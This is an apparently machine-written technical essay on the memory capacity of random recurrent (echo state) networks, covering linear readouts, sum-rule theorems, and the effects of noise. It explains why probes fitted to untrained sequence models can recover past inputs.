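# Memory capacity of random recurrent networks and what it predicts for probes of untrained sequence models

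## Random recurrent networks, linear readouts and probes

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Training normally adjusts the network's weights until the hidden state contains what a task requires. But the hidden state of a network with random weights also retains traces of recent inputs, and ordinary regression can recover some of them. The study of such networks, called reservoir computing, dates from about 2001. It is relevant to interpreting trained language models because probing, a common method for examining them, also fits a regression to a network's internal state.

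In probing, a researcher feeds text to a model whose weights stay frozen, collects the hidden states, and fits a small classifier or regression, called the probe, to predict some property of the text from them. When the probe does well, researchers usually conclude that the model has learned to represent the property. However, Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that probes identified neighbouring words better from untrained LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, than from any LSTM they had trained. An untrained network hasn't learned to store the previous word, but a probe can still recover it because the input passes through the hidden state and takes some time to fade from it.

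### The state equation

A simple recurrent network follows one rule:

x_t = f(A x_{t−1} + C z_t)

Here t counts the steps and z_t is the input at step t. In most of the theory z_t is a single number, while in a language model it is the embedding vector of a token, a discrete symbol such as a word. The hidden state x_t is a vector of N numbers, one for each unit of the network. The N-by-N matrix A holds the recurrent weights. Its entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j at the previous step affects unit i at the current step. The matrix C feeds the input to the units. The function f acts on each unit separately and is often tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. In a linear network f returns its input unchanged. The notation follows *Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2024); much of the older literature writes W, W^in and u for A,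 C and z.

In an echo state network, A and C are random and stay as they are. An untrained model is in the same position, since its weights are still the random numbers of its initialization. (An LSTM has a more elaborate rule, with gates, but it too computes the new state from the old state and the current input.)

For a linear network, substituting the rule into itself gives the whole history at once:

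x_t = C z_t + A C z_{t−1} + A² C z_{t−2} + A³ C z_{t−3} + …

The current state is the sum of contributions from every past input, and the input from j steps ago enters along its own direction, A^j C. Contributions fade at a rate that depends on the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In the long run, each further step multiplies a contribution by roughly that number. At a spectral radius of 0.9, the contribution from 20 steps ago still has about 12 per cent of its original size, and at 0.5 it has about a millionth.

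The starting state fades in the same way. Suppose two copies of a linear network start in different states and receive identical inputs. Because the inputs cancel, the difference between the two states after t steps is A^t times the initial difference. This shrinks to zero for every pair of starting states if and only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. The current state then depends only on the input history, a condition called the echo state property. Jaeger (2001) introduced the term in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, describing the state as an "echo" of the inputs.

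The condition is less simple for tanh units. Jaeger proved that the property holds if the largest singular value of A, the most by which A can stretch any vector, is below 1. He also proved that it fails if the spectral radius is above 1 and zero is among the permitted inputs. Neither result covers the range between those two bounds. Every standard network Jaeger had tried with a spectral radius below 1 had the property, and practitioners have mostly used that as a rule of thumb. A network with a spectral radius above 1 can still have the property for some ranges of input. Jaeger's example is a single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2. Without input, it settles near +0.96 or −0.96, depending on where it started. If the inputs always lie between 3 and 4, they push the unit into the flat part of the tanh curve, and the starting state ceases to matter.

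The designer of an echo state network chooses the spectral radius by rescaling A, whereas in an untrained language model the initialization scheme determines it.

### Linear readouts and the share of variance explained

A linear readout is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, usually with a constant added. Its weights are the only part of an echo state network that anyone fits. The procedure in Jaeger's *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* (2002) is short. Run the random network on an input sequence, discard the first stretch of states so that the starting state has washed out, store the remaining states as the rows of a matrix X, and store the desired outputs in a vector y. The weights with the smallest mean squared error are then

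w = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Many researchers use ridge regression, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of XᵀX to keep the weights from growing very large. The fit requires no gradient descent and cannot get stuck in a bad local optimum. Jaeger, in *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks*, calls it a linear and uniquely solvable task.

The readout weights are unique only if the data contain enough different states. In one of Jaeger's 2001 experiments, a 400-unit network had to reproduce the melody of "The House of the Rising Sun", a loop of 48 steps. After the washout, the network repeated the same 48 states, so the regression had 48 independent equations for 400 unknown weights and fitted the melody to machine precision. When the network ran on its own output, it played the tune correctly for a while and then drifted into something else. Adding a little noise during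 fitting fixed this. The general lesson is to score any readout on data not used to fit it.

The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the readout accounts for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the target)

A perfect readout scores 1, and a readout that always guesses the target's average scores 0.

A network of two linear units is enough to show how a readout separates one past input from the rest. Let the units ignore each other, let the input enter both with weight 1, and let their recurrent weights be 0.5 and −0.5. Their states are

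first unit: z_t + z_{t−1}/2 + z_{t−2}/4 + z_{t−3}/8 + …

second unit: z_t − z_{t−1}/2 + z_{t−2}/4 − z_{t−3}/8 + …

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the current input and leaves z_{t−1} + z_{t−3}/4 + z_{t−5}/16 and so on, which is the previous input plus weak remnants of older ones. For white-noise input, whose values at different times are uncorrelated, the best multiple of this difference predicts the previous input with an R² of 15/16, or about 0.94. The regression can do this because the two units respond to the past differently, so it can find a combination in which nearly everything else cancels, even though the network was not built to store the previous input. For the input two steps back, the best readout reaches an R² of only 0.06, because two units allow only two independent combinations, and the current and previous inputs more or less use them up.

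The tutorial reports the same kind of test on a random network of 20 tanh units with a spectral radius of 0.8. The inputs were independent random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and separate readouts were trained to recover the input from 4, 8, 16 and 20 steps earlier (the lag). The mean squared errors on new data were 0.0000047, 0.00070, 0.040 and 0.12. Since such inputs have a variance of about 0.083, R² is more than 0.999 at lag 4, about 0.99 at lag 8 and about 0.52 at lag 16. At lag 20 the error is larger than the variance, so R² is negative and a constant guess would have done better. R² can be negative here only because the errors were measured on new data rather than on the data used for the fit.

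### A probe is a readout

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a set-up with two models. The original model turns an input into internal representations on the way to its output. A separately fitted classifier maps those representations to a property of interest, such as a word's part of speech. The original model does not change while the researcher fits the classifier. These steps match those of the echo state recipe one for one.

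| | Echo state network | Probe of a sequence model |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | random recurrent network | frozen model, trained or untrained |
| Data for the fit | hidden states after the washout | hidden states from a chosen layer |
| Target | desired output, such as an earlier input | label, such as the previous word |
| Fitted | readout weights | probe weights |
| Score | squared error or R² | accuracy or R² |

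A linear regression probe of an untrained recurrent network differs from a reservoir computing readout only in purpose. An engineer fits the readout to get a useful output, and an interpretability researcher fits the probe to learn about the model. Zhang and Bowman described their untrained baseline as part of the reservoir computing tradition. *No Training Required* (2019) used random LSTMs alongside echo state networks to encode sentences.

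Some probes are not fitted by plain linear regression. A probe for words must choose among many classes and often uses logistic regression, which still computes one weighted sum per class but fits the weights to a different measure of error. In *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing*, Kleyko, Kymn and colleagues (2025) instead use plain regression to read symbols from echo state networks, fitting one output per symbol and taking the largest. Other probes are small neural networks. With enough data, these can do whatever a linear probe can, and possibly more, so a result about linear readouts gives a lower bound on their performance. The gap may be small in practice. In the sentence-encoder experiments of *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), logistic regression came close to the neural probes on most properties.

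The match between reservoir readouts and linear probes explains why untrained models are difficult to use as controls. Belinkov cites several studies that ran probes on randomized models and concludes that "even random features capture significant information". For recurrent networks, results from reservoir computing can be used to predict which information the random features should capture and how much of it.

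### Where the idea came from

Around 2000, training a recurrent network was slow and often failed. In a 2001 report, Jaeger proposed leaving the recurrent weights untrained and training only the output weights. A large random network already produces many different responses to its input, which Jaeger called a "reservoir", and the output weights only need to combine them.

Working independently, Maass, Natschläger and Markram (2002) arrived at nearly the same design from neuroscience in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States*. They wanted to know how interconnected spiking neurons in the cortex could compute anything about a changing input without first settling into a stable pattern. They compared the network to a liquid into which pebbles are dropped, where the ripples at any moment reflect recent disturbances as well as the present one, and called the design a liquid state machine.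 Its readout has no memory of its own, so it can use information about past inputs only if the current state contains it. The same is true of a probe that receives a single hidden state.

The melody task had already raised the question of how far back the trace reaches. The tune has eight equal notes in a row where the end of the loop meets its beginning, and Jaeger pointed out that the network needed a memory of at least nine steps to know when to move on. In a further report, which the 2002 tutorial summarizes, he proposed a general test that involves driving the network with white noise, fitting one readout for each lag, and recording the R² of each. These values, written MC_τ for lag τ, form the memory curve, and their sum over all lags is the total memory capacity, MC. Soon afterwards, White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004) studied the question for linear networks in *Short-Term Memory in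 Orthogonal Neural Networks*.

Independent random inputs are the right choice for such a test because the current input then contains no information about earlier ones. *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) includes a control in which the same readout receives only the current input and no carried state, and it scores exactly 0 at every lag from 1 upwards. In text, neighbouring words are related, so a probe given "York" can predict that the previous word was "New" without any memory.

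### What the probes look for

Three kinds of target recur in probing work, and they make different demands on the hidden state.

The probe target closest to Jaeger's test is the token k steps back. Kleyko and colleagues use a symbolic version of the test, in which the network receives random symbols from an alphabet of size D and a readout must identify the symbol from a given number of steps ago. Chance accuracy is 1/D. Probes sometimes count from the start of the sequence instead. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) fits one linear probe per position to the final state of a trained recurrent encoder, so for the sequence 2, 1, 7, 5, 10, 5 the second probe should return 1. This is equivalent to probing for the token 4 steps back, because the second of six numbers is at lag 4.

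A recurrent network does not usually receive its position in the sequence, the number of steps since the start, as an input. A probe can then recover position only from how the state moves away from its starting value, or from inputs that differ between early and late positions. The echo state property limits the first source, which disappears once the state no longer depends on its starting value.

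The last target is a function of the history, meaning anything computed from several inputs. One of Jaeger's early test tasks was to name which of twenty input channels last carried a pulse. In a recent example from a trained transformer, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses linear regressions on hidden states of 4,096 entries to recover the difference between numbers in a sequence, with R² among the scores. The state of a linear network is a weighted sum of past inputs, and so is any linear readout of it. Such a readout can therefore represent a difference of two inputs, but not the product of two independent, zero-mean inputs. Tanh units can supply some nonlinear functions. In Jaeger's first demonstration, a readout from 100 such units turned a sine wave into half its seventh power with a test error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, although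 a noiseless periodic input is among the easiest cases.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these targets comes from theorems, simulations and probing experiments. The theorems are exact, but most concern linear networks with white-noise input and a readout fitted with unlimited data and perfect arithmetic. They give the most that a linear readout could recover under those conditions. Simulations can add noise, tanh units and finite samples one at a time to show how much each reduces recovery. Their results need some care because they also depend on the computer's rounding. Ballarin and colleagues trace many published disagreements with the theorems to numerical error.

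Probing experiments use the models and text that people care about, but they change many things at once, including the architecture, the layer, the type of probe, the amount of labelled data and the regularities of language. A single accuracy figure therefore rarely isolates the network's memory. Probing experiments also measure only what a probe can decode, and Belinkov stresses that a probe can decode a property from a model's states even if the property plays no part in the model's own predictions.

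## Theorems on how much past input a linear readout can recover

A linear network with N units and random weights has a total memory capacity of exactly N. No network of N units, trained or untrained, can exceed this total on white-noise input. The proof takes a few lines of matrix algebra, and the formula it uses also gives the R² at each lag.

### Definitions

Jaeger's memory test yields one R² per lag. With unlimited data, the value for lag τ is

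MC_τ = 1 − min_w E[(z_{t−τ} − wᵀx_t)²] / Var(z_t)

Here E is the average over all input histories, and the minimum runs over all possible readout weights w. The input is white noise, a single number at each step with mean zero. The total memory capacity is the sum of the whole curve:

MC = MC_0 + MC_1 + MC_2 + …

Each term lies between 0 and 1. A network has an MC of 5 if a linear readout can recover five past inputs perfectly and no others, or if it can recover half the variance of each of ten past inputs and none of the rest.

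Authors differ on where the sum starts. Ballarin and colleagues include lag 0, the current input, to measure everything the state contains about the input. Jaeger's tutorial and Rodan and Tiňo's *Minimum Complexity Echo State Network* start at lag 1. The two totals differ by MC_0, which is at most 1. The sums below start at lag 0 unless stated otherwise.

### A formula for the memory curve

The best readout for a given lag is an ordinary least-squares fit, so its error has a closed form. Write Γ for the covariance matrix of the hidden state and p_τ for the list of covariances between each unit and the input τ steps back. A readout with weights w has a mean squared error of

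Var(z) − 2wᵀp_τ + wᵀΓw

This is smallest at w = Γ⁻¹p_τ, where it equals Var(z) − p_τᵀΓ⁻¹p_τ. Substituting into the definition gives

MC_τ = p_τᵀ Γ⁻¹ p_τ / Var(z)

So far the argument applies to any network whose state has an invertible covariance matrix. In a linear network, both ingredients follow from the expansion of the state into past inputs, x_t = C z_t + A C z_{t−1} + A² C z_{t−2} + …. The inputs are uncorrelated, so only the term containing z_{t−τ} contributes to p_τ, and

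p_τ = Var(z) A^τ C

For the same reason all the cross terms drop out of the covariance matrix, which leaves

Γ = Var(z) G, with G = Σ_j A^j C Cᵀ (Aᵀ)^j

The variance of the input cancels, and the result is

MC_τ = Cᵀ (Aᵀ)^τ G⁻¹ A^τ C

The input from τ steps ago moves the current state along the vector A^τ C. The matrix G measures how much all the inputs together make the state vary in each direction. An input is easy to recover if it moves the state in a direction that the other inputs hardly affect, even if the movement is tiny. Because the input variance cancels, scaling the input does not change a linear network's memory curve.

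We can check the formula on the two-unit network from the previous section, which has recurrent weights 0.5 and −0.5 and both input weights equal to 1. Its matrix G has 4/3 on the diagonal and 4/5 off the diagonal. The formula gives 15/16 at lags 0 and 1, 15/256 at lags 2 and 3, 15/4096 at lags 4 and 5, and so on. These values add up to exactly 2, the number of units.

### Why the sum equals the number of units

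The general proof, which Ballarin and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, uses the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. A single number is its own trace, and tr(XY) = tr(YX) whenever both products exist. Starting from the formula for the memory curve:

MC = Σ_τ Cᵀ (Aᵀ)^τ G⁻¹ A^τ C

= Σ_τ tr( Cᵀ (Aᵀ)^τ G⁻¹ A^τ C ), since each term is a single number

= Σ_τ tr( G⁻¹ A^τ C Cᵀ (Aᵀ)^τ ), moving the first factors to the end

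= tr( G⁻¹ Σ_τ A^τ C Cᵀ (Aᵀ)^τ ), since G⁻¹ is the same in every term

= tr( G⁻¹ G ), since the sum is the definition of G

= tr( I ) = N

The argument requires nothing of A and C except that A has a spectral radius below 1, so that the sums converge, and that G is invertible.

Adding up the same quantities in a different way makes it obvious why N is also a ceiling for nonlinear networks. Any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the memory curve unchanged, since a linear readout can undo it. We can therefore choose coordinates in which the N entries of the state are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In those coordinates, MC_τ is the sum, over the N entries, of the squared correlation between each entry and the input τ steps back.

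Because the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, the sum of an entry's squared correlations with all past inputs is the share of its variance that a linear combination of those inputs can explain. This share cannot exceed 1, so the total over N entries is at most N. In a linear network, each entry is a linear combination of past inputs, so its share is exactly 1 and the total is N. In a network of tanh units, part of each entry consists of products and powers of inputs. That part accounts for some of the entry's variance but doesn't help recover any single input, so the total usually falls below N.

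Jaeger first stated the bound as 1 ≤ MC ≤ N for echo state networks with independent inputs. *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) extended the upper bound to recurrent networks in general, whether their weights are random or trained. Its lower bound is 0 instead of 1, which allows for cases such as a network whose units respond only to the square of an input symmetric around zero. *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2025) showed that, for the usual kind of bounded units, rescaling the input alone can lower MC from N to 1.

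### Networks with less than full capacity

The trace argument fails if G has no inverse, which happens when the inputs move the state in only some of its possible directions. Suppose every unit has recurrent weight 0.5 and no connection to the others. The units' states are then identical up to a constant factor, so a thousand units contain no more information than one. A single unit with recurrent weight a has MC_τ = (1 − a²)a^{2τ}. At a = 0.5, this gives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05 for τ = 0, 1 and 2, and the sum over all delays is 1.

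The general rule involves the controllability matrix, which places the first N input directions side by side:

R = ( C | AC | A²C | … | A^{N−1}C )

The rank of R is the number of its columns that are linearly independent. Later directions such as A^N C can be left out, because the Nth power of an N-by-N matrix is always a combination of the lower powers. Jaeger had shown that a linear network reaches MC = N exactly when R has full rank. Gonon and colleagues proved the more general statement that

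MC = rank R

Researchers in reservoir computing had long assumed this, but according to Gonon and colleagues nobody had proved it. Their proof replaces a rank-deficient network with a smaller one. If the rank is r, the state stays in an r-dimensional subspace, and a linear network with r units has the same input-output behaviour and hence the same memory curve. The smaller network has an invertible covariance matrix, so its capacity is r. The theorem as stated also assumes that the largest singular value of A is below 1 and that the smaller network's recurrent matrix has a full set of eigenvectors and no zero eigenvalue.

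The matrix R comes from control theory, where an engineer chooses inputs to steer the state. If the state starts at zero, then after N inputs it equals R multiplied by the list of those inputs, newest first. If R has full rank, some sequence of N inputs leads to any desired state. Full rank also guarantees memory of the inputs, because multiplying the state by R⁻¹ returns all N of them exactly.

A sequence model usually starts each text from a state of zeros. If a full-rank linear network with N units starts this way, a linear readout can perfectly recover every input so far during the first N steps, using the same weights at every step. The sum rule forces a trade-off between lags only from step N + 1, when there are more inputs than units.

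### Random weights almost always give full rank

When A has a full set of eigenvectors, a repeated eigenvalue reduces the rank, as in the example of identical units. So does a C with no component along one of A's eigenvectors, because the input then never excites that part of the network. Both cases require exact coincidences among the weights. *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems* (2021) first proved that C, AC, …, A^{N−1}C are linearly independent with probability one if the entries of A and C are drawn independently from distributions in which no single value has positive probability. Ballarin and colleagues note that the proof came from Friedrich Philipp.

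The columns of R are linearly independent unless its determinant is zero. This determinant is a polynomial in the N² + N entries of A and C, and it is not zero everywhere, because R is the identity matrix for a chain in which each unit passes its value to the next. Suppose the entries are drawn one at a time. A polynomial in one variable that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, and a draw from a continuous distribution hits one of them with probability zero, so the determinant is nonzero with probability one. Rescaling A to a chosen spectral radius afterwards keeps the columns independent, since it only multiplies each column by a nonzero constant.

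Gaussian and uniform initializations satisfy the condition. Sparse matrices, in which many entries are exactly zero, do not satisfy it, but they can still have full rank. The delay line below is mostly zeros but has full capacity.

Together, these results show that almost every choice of weights gives a linear recurrent network the maximum total memory, without special design or training. Because the same maximum applies to trained networks, training cannot increase the total. It can only change how the total is distributed over the lags or, in a nonlinear network, exchange some of it for other functions of the input. Ballarin and colleagues draw a similar lesson for engineers. Many papers recommend particular linear designs, such as sparsely connected networks, because they appear to have more memory, but in theory the dense alternatives already have the maximum.

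If a probe recovers the previous input from a trained linear network, that doesn't show that training made the recovery possible, because the theorem implies that nearly any other weights would also have allowed some recovery. Only the amount recovered at a particular lag could distinguish the trained network from an untrained one.

### The shape of the curve

The total capacity gives little information about recovery at individual lags. With N = 100, the total could come from perfect recovery of the last 100 inputs or from 10 per cent recovery of each of the last 1,000.

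The curve of a linear network never rises as the lag increases, a property Jaeger called monotonic forgetting. Suppose the weights w are the best ones for recovering the input at lag τ + 1. Since x_t = A x_{t−1} + C z_t, the readout's output is a weighted sum of the previous state plus a multiple of the newest input. The newest input is uncorrelated with the target, so it can only add error. Dropping it leaves a readout of the previous state, from which the same target is only τ steps away, with an error no larger than before. Recovery at lag τ is therefore at least as good as at lag τ + 1.

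Together with the sum rule, this limits recovery at long lags. The first τ + 1 values are all at least MC_τ and add up to at most N, so MC_τ ≤ N/(τ + 1). In a 100-unit linear network, no readout can explain more than half the variance of the input from 199 steps back, whatever the weights.

At the other end of the curve there is an exact formula. Separating the first term from the definition of G gives G = CCᵀ + AGAᵀ, and taking determinants leads to

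MC_0 = 1 − det(A)²

The determinant of A is the product of its eigenvalues. In the two-unit network it is −0.25, which gives the 15/16 found above. With many units, the product is tiny unless nearly all the eigenvalues have magnitude close to 1. The eigenvalues of a large matrix with independent random entries spread over a whole disc, including its centre, so their product is tiny and a linear readout can recover the current input almost perfectly.

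The eigenvalues in fact determine the entire curve, and the input weights have no effect on it. To see why, suppose that A has N distinct eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_N, and describe the state in terms of the corresponding eigenvectors. The network then separates into N independent units (possibly with complex values), each with its own recurrent weight:

s_t = λ_i s_{t−1} + c_i z_t, so that s_t = c_i (z_t + λ_i z_{t−1} + λ_i² z_{t−2} + …)

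The numbers c_i are the input weights C expressed in the new coordinates. Each c_i only scales the whole history of its unit, and a linear readout can undo the scaling by dividing by c_i. Changing C therefore does not change any MC_τ, as long as no c_i is zero.

Ballarin and colleagues call this property input mask neutrality, after a common name for the vector C. In matrix form, the factors c_i and the eigenvectors cancel out of the formula for the memory curve and leave

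MC_τ = 1ᵀ (Λ*)^τ L⁻¹ Λ^τ 1

where 1 stands for a column of N ones, Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, the star denotes the conjugate transpose, and L has the entry 1/(1 − λ_k λ̄_l) in row k and column l. Two networks with the same eigenvalues have the same memory curve, however different their weights look. The neutrality also holds for stationary inputs with correlations over time. Noise in the state breaks it, because a larger input weight then makes the input stand out more clearly.

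### The delay line

The simplest network with full capacity is a chain. The input enters the first unit with weight 1, and at each step every unit passes its value to the next one. The state is a list of the most recent inputs:

x_t = (z_t, z_{t−1}, …, z_{t−N+1})

Here C, AC, …, A^{N−1}C are the N coordinate directions, A^N C is zero, and G is the identity matrix. The memory curve is 1 for lags 0 to N − 1 and 0 afterwards, and sums to N. Ballarin and colleagues print the range as 0 to N, which is off by one, since N units cannot hold N + 1 inputs. Rodan and Tiňo give the capacity of the same network as N − 1 because they leave out lag 0.

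Replacing the weight of 1 between neighbouring units with 0.5 does not, in theory, change how much past input a linear readout can recover. With ten units, the oldest input is 512 times smaller by the time it reaches the end of the chain, but a readout weight of 512 restores it exactly.

### The ring

Connecting the end of the chain back to the beginning gives a ring, in which an input circulates and loses strength with every step. Let each connection have weight ρ, which is then also the spectral radius, and let the input enter at the first unit. By the neutrality result, this choice of C stands for nearly all others. After N steps an input is back where it started, reduced by the factor ρ^N, and it mixes with the new input. With N = 10 and ρ = 0.9, the first unit contains

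z_t + 0.35 z_{t−10} + 0.12 z_{t−20} + …

The second unit contains 0.9 times the same mixture for the inputs at lags 1, 11, 21 and so on. No two units share an input, so G is diagonal, and the share of each unit's variance that belongs to one input can be read off directly. For the newest input in each unit it is

1 / (1 + ρ^{2N} + ρ^{4N} + …) = 1 − ρ^{2N}

An input that has gone round the ring k times has a share ρ^{2kN} times as large. For lags from kN to (k + 1)N − 1, therefore,

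MC_τ = ρ^{2kN} (1 − ρ^{2N})

With ten units and ρ = 0.9, ρ^{2N} is about 0.12. The curve is flat at 0.88 for lags 0 to 9, then drops to 0.11 for lags 10 to 19 and 0.01 for lags 20 to 29. Summing the ten lags at each level gives 8.78 + 1.07 + 0.13, and the small remainder from lags of 30 and above brings the total to 10.

The effect of the spectral radius on this staircase may be surprising:

| Spectral radius (N = 10) | MC_τ, lags 0–9 | MC_τ, lags 10–19 | MC_τ, lags 20–29 | Sum over lags 30 and above |
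|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 5.47 |

Raising the spectral radius makes old inputs fade more slowly, which improves recovery at long lags. It worsens recovery at short lags by the same total amount, because the old inputs remain in the state and interfere with recent ones. A probe for the previous input can therefore perform poorly even when the network's spectral radius is close to 1.

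In a larger example from Jaeger's tutorial, a 400-unit linear network with an almost unitary weight matrix (one that rotates the state and barely shrinks it) came close to the ideal curve, with a measured capacity near 400. After Jaeger rescaled the matrix to a spectral radius of 0.999, the measured curve started at only about 0.5 but extended far beyond lag 400, and the area under it was still close to 400. The ring formula gives a first step of height 1 − 0.999^800, or 0.55. A third linear network, with ordinary random weights, should also have reached 400, but its measured capacity was about 120, which Jaeger attributed to rounding errors.

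Rodan and Tiňo prove the ring result for any input weights whose N cyclic rotations are linearly independent. Their formula for the total, N − (1 − ρ^{2N}), depends on the spectral radius ρ only because the sum leaves out the current input. The subtracted term is MC_0, so including it brings the total to N. The formula helps explain why Jaeger measured 19.2 for a network of 20 units with a spectral radius of 0.98, a result he suspected was due to numerical error. For a ring of that size and spectral radius, the sum from lag 1 is 19.4 even with perfect arithmetic.

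Rodan and Tiňo also ran simulations with 20 linear units and a separate readout for each lag from 1 to 40. Over ten runs, the measured capacity averaged 19.48 for a ring with ρ = 0.5, 19.44 for a delay line and 18.25 for a sparse random network. The exact value for both the ring and the delay line is 19. Their measured averages are higher because estimating capacity from finite data tends to inflate R² at lags where there is nothing to recover.

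### What the theorems assume

The definition of MC_τ uses the best possible weights, which a researcher could find only with unlimited data, and the proofs assume exact arithmetic and a noise-free state. The results depend heavily on these assumptions. In the chain with connections of 0.5, the oldest input is perfectly recoverable under the theorem, but its readout weight doubles with every added unit. At 100 units the weight is about 6 × 10²⁹, and the readout multiplies any disturbance in the last unit by the same factor.

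The theory also assumes a scalar input. When the input at each step is a vector, as with word embeddings, all its components must share the N dimensions of the state.

The distribution of the input does not matter for a linear network. Coin flips of ±1 and Gaussian numbers give the same curve, provided that values at different times are uncorrelated. Correlated inputs can push the total above N, because recovering one input then also gives partial information about its neighbours. Gonon and colleagues derive the bound

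MC ≤ N (1 + 2 Σ_{j≥1} |γ(j)| / γ(0))

where γ(j) is the covariance between inputs j steps apart. If the correlation halves with every step, the sum is 1 and the bound is 3N, though the actual total may be well below that. A probing score on correlated data therefore combines what the state retains with what the data make predictable. For uncorrelated inputs, by contrast, Gonon and colleagues prove that a linear readout of the state explains none of the variance of future inputs.

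The ceiling of N applies only to linear readouts. Consider a single linear unit with recurrent weight 1/3 that receives a random sequence of +1s and −1s. Its linear memory curve starts at 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 and sums to 1. But all the older inputs together can add or subtract at most 1/2, so the state always has the same sign as the current input. Subtracting that input and multiplying by 3 gives the previous state, whose sign gives the previous input. Repeating this recovers the whole history from one number, if the arithmetic is exact. For inputs that take only a few distinct values, as tokens do, a neural-network probe can in principle recover far more than the theorems allow for a linear readout.

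## Noise, numerical precision and sample size

In theory, a linear network with 1,000 units and random weights has a total memory capacity of 1,000. This result assumes a noise-free state, exact arithmetic and unlimited data. With slight noise in the state, a probe of the same network may recover fewer than 100 past inputs, because old inputs leave only tiny traces in the state and small errors can obscure them.

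### Noise in the state

White and colleagues added noise to the linear network:

x_t = A x_{t−1} + C z_t + η_t

Here η_t is a new random vector at each step, with variance ε in every unit. The input has variance 1 and the vector C has length 1, so ε measures the noise relative to the input. Since the noise enters the state itself, the network carries it forward together with the inputs.

The covariance matrix of the state now has two parts:

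Γ = G + εH, with H = Σ_j A^j (Aᵀ)^j

G comes from the inputs, as before, and εH from the accumulated noise. Repeating the trace argument gives

MC = tr(Γ⁻¹G) = tr(Γ⁻¹(Γ − εH)) = N − ε tr(Γ⁻¹H)

In the noise-free theorem, the total memory capacity is N because each direction of the state contributes one full unit. With noise, each direction contributes only the fraction of its variance that comes from the inputs, in coordinates that keep the input and noise parts separate. A direction therefore contributes almost nothing when the inputs cause far less of its variance than the noise does.

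In a delay line, the strength of the connections matters only when there is noise. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the best readout of a chain with connections of 0.5 has an R² of 0.65 at lag 6 and 0.31 at lag 7, however many units the chain has. With connections of 1, R² is still 0.99 at lag 99, because the noise builds up slowly and the input does not shrink.

White and colleagues then turned to random orthogonal networks, in which A rotates the state and shrinks it slightly. They write α for the square of the spectral radius, so each step multiplies the variance due to an old input by α. Noise from earlier steps shrinks at the same rate, and its total variance in any direction is ε(1 + α + α² + …), or ε/(1 − α). In a wide network, the directions along which recent inputs enter are nearly perpendicular, so the inputs hardly interfere with one another. The R² at lag k is therefore the input's share of the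 variance along its own direction:

m(k) = α^k / (α^k + ε/(1 − α))

The formula is exact in the limit of large N with α and ε fixed. With α = 0.9, a spectral radius of about 0.95, and ε = 10⁻⁴, the accumulated noise has variance 0.001, and R² is 0.99 at lag 20, 0.94 at lag 40, 0.49 at lag 66 and 0.03 at lag 100. The capacity, which is the sum of R² over all lags, is about 66. N does not appear in the formula, so the capacity is still about 66 for a network of 10,000 units.

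A larger α makes old inputs fade more slowly, but it also lets more noise accumulate. For small ε, the best compromise is α ≈ 1 − eε, where e is 2.718…, and R² then falls below one half at a lag of about 1/(eε). With ε = 10⁻⁴, that lag is about 3,700, but only in a network with many more than 3,700 units. In smaller networks, interference between inputs limits memory before noise does, as it did in the ring. White and colleagues found that 400 orthogonal units performed best at α = 0.98 with this amount of noise.

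### Capacity and network width

The lag at which R² falls below one half can grow in proportion to N, but only if ε and 1 − α both shrink in proportion to 1/N. For 1,000 orthogonal units with α = 0.99 and ε = 4 × 10⁻⁵, White and colleagues' approximation puts this lag at about 480. The weights need not be exactly orthogonal, since deleting some units did little damage as long as the researchers refitted the readout afterwards.

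White and colleagues simulated networks with independent Gaussian weights at several sizes, with α = 0.999 and ε = 0.01/N, averaging over 50 networks. Capacity grew more slowly than N, though they had no proof for this case. Values of α still closer to 1 made the memory curves irregular. Ganguli and Sompolinsky later summarized the finding in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing* as showing that, under noise, memory scales with size in orthogonal networks but not in generic ones. Doubling the width of an untrained model with independent random recurrent weights should therefore less than double the number of past inputs that a probe can recover.

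A similar slowdown occurs when a readout uses more of the units in a fixed network. Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, simulated noisy random networks of N = 1,000 tanh units and fitted readouts to L of them. Capacity rose with L, but each additional unit contributed less. The same input drives every unit, so their activity is correlated and each new unit partly repeats the others. The correlation between any two units is weak, of order 1/√N, and earlier theories ignored it and predicted that capacity would grow in proportion to L. Takasu and Aoyagi showed that these weak correlations add up once L is of order √N. Across 100 random settings of the recurrent strength, input strength and noise, the slowdown tended to start earlier when correlations were stronger.

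Noise can also come from the input rather than from the units. *Memory Uncertainty Relation and Harmonic Memory in Random Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that a certain level of input noise can improve short-term memory.

### The Fisher memory curve

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, measured memory without a readout. They asked how much a small change in one past input would alter the probability distribution of the noisy state. If the noise is Gaussian, the state for a given input history is Gaussian with covariance εH, and its Fisher information about the input k steps back is

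J(k) = Cᵀ (Aᵀ)^k (εH)⁻¹ A^k C

The formula for MC_k with noise is the formula for J(k) with Γ in place of εH. The matrix Γ includes the variation caused by all the inputs, while εH includes only the noise. J(k) is therefore the signal-to-noise ratio for one input when all the others are known, and interference between inputs does not lower it.

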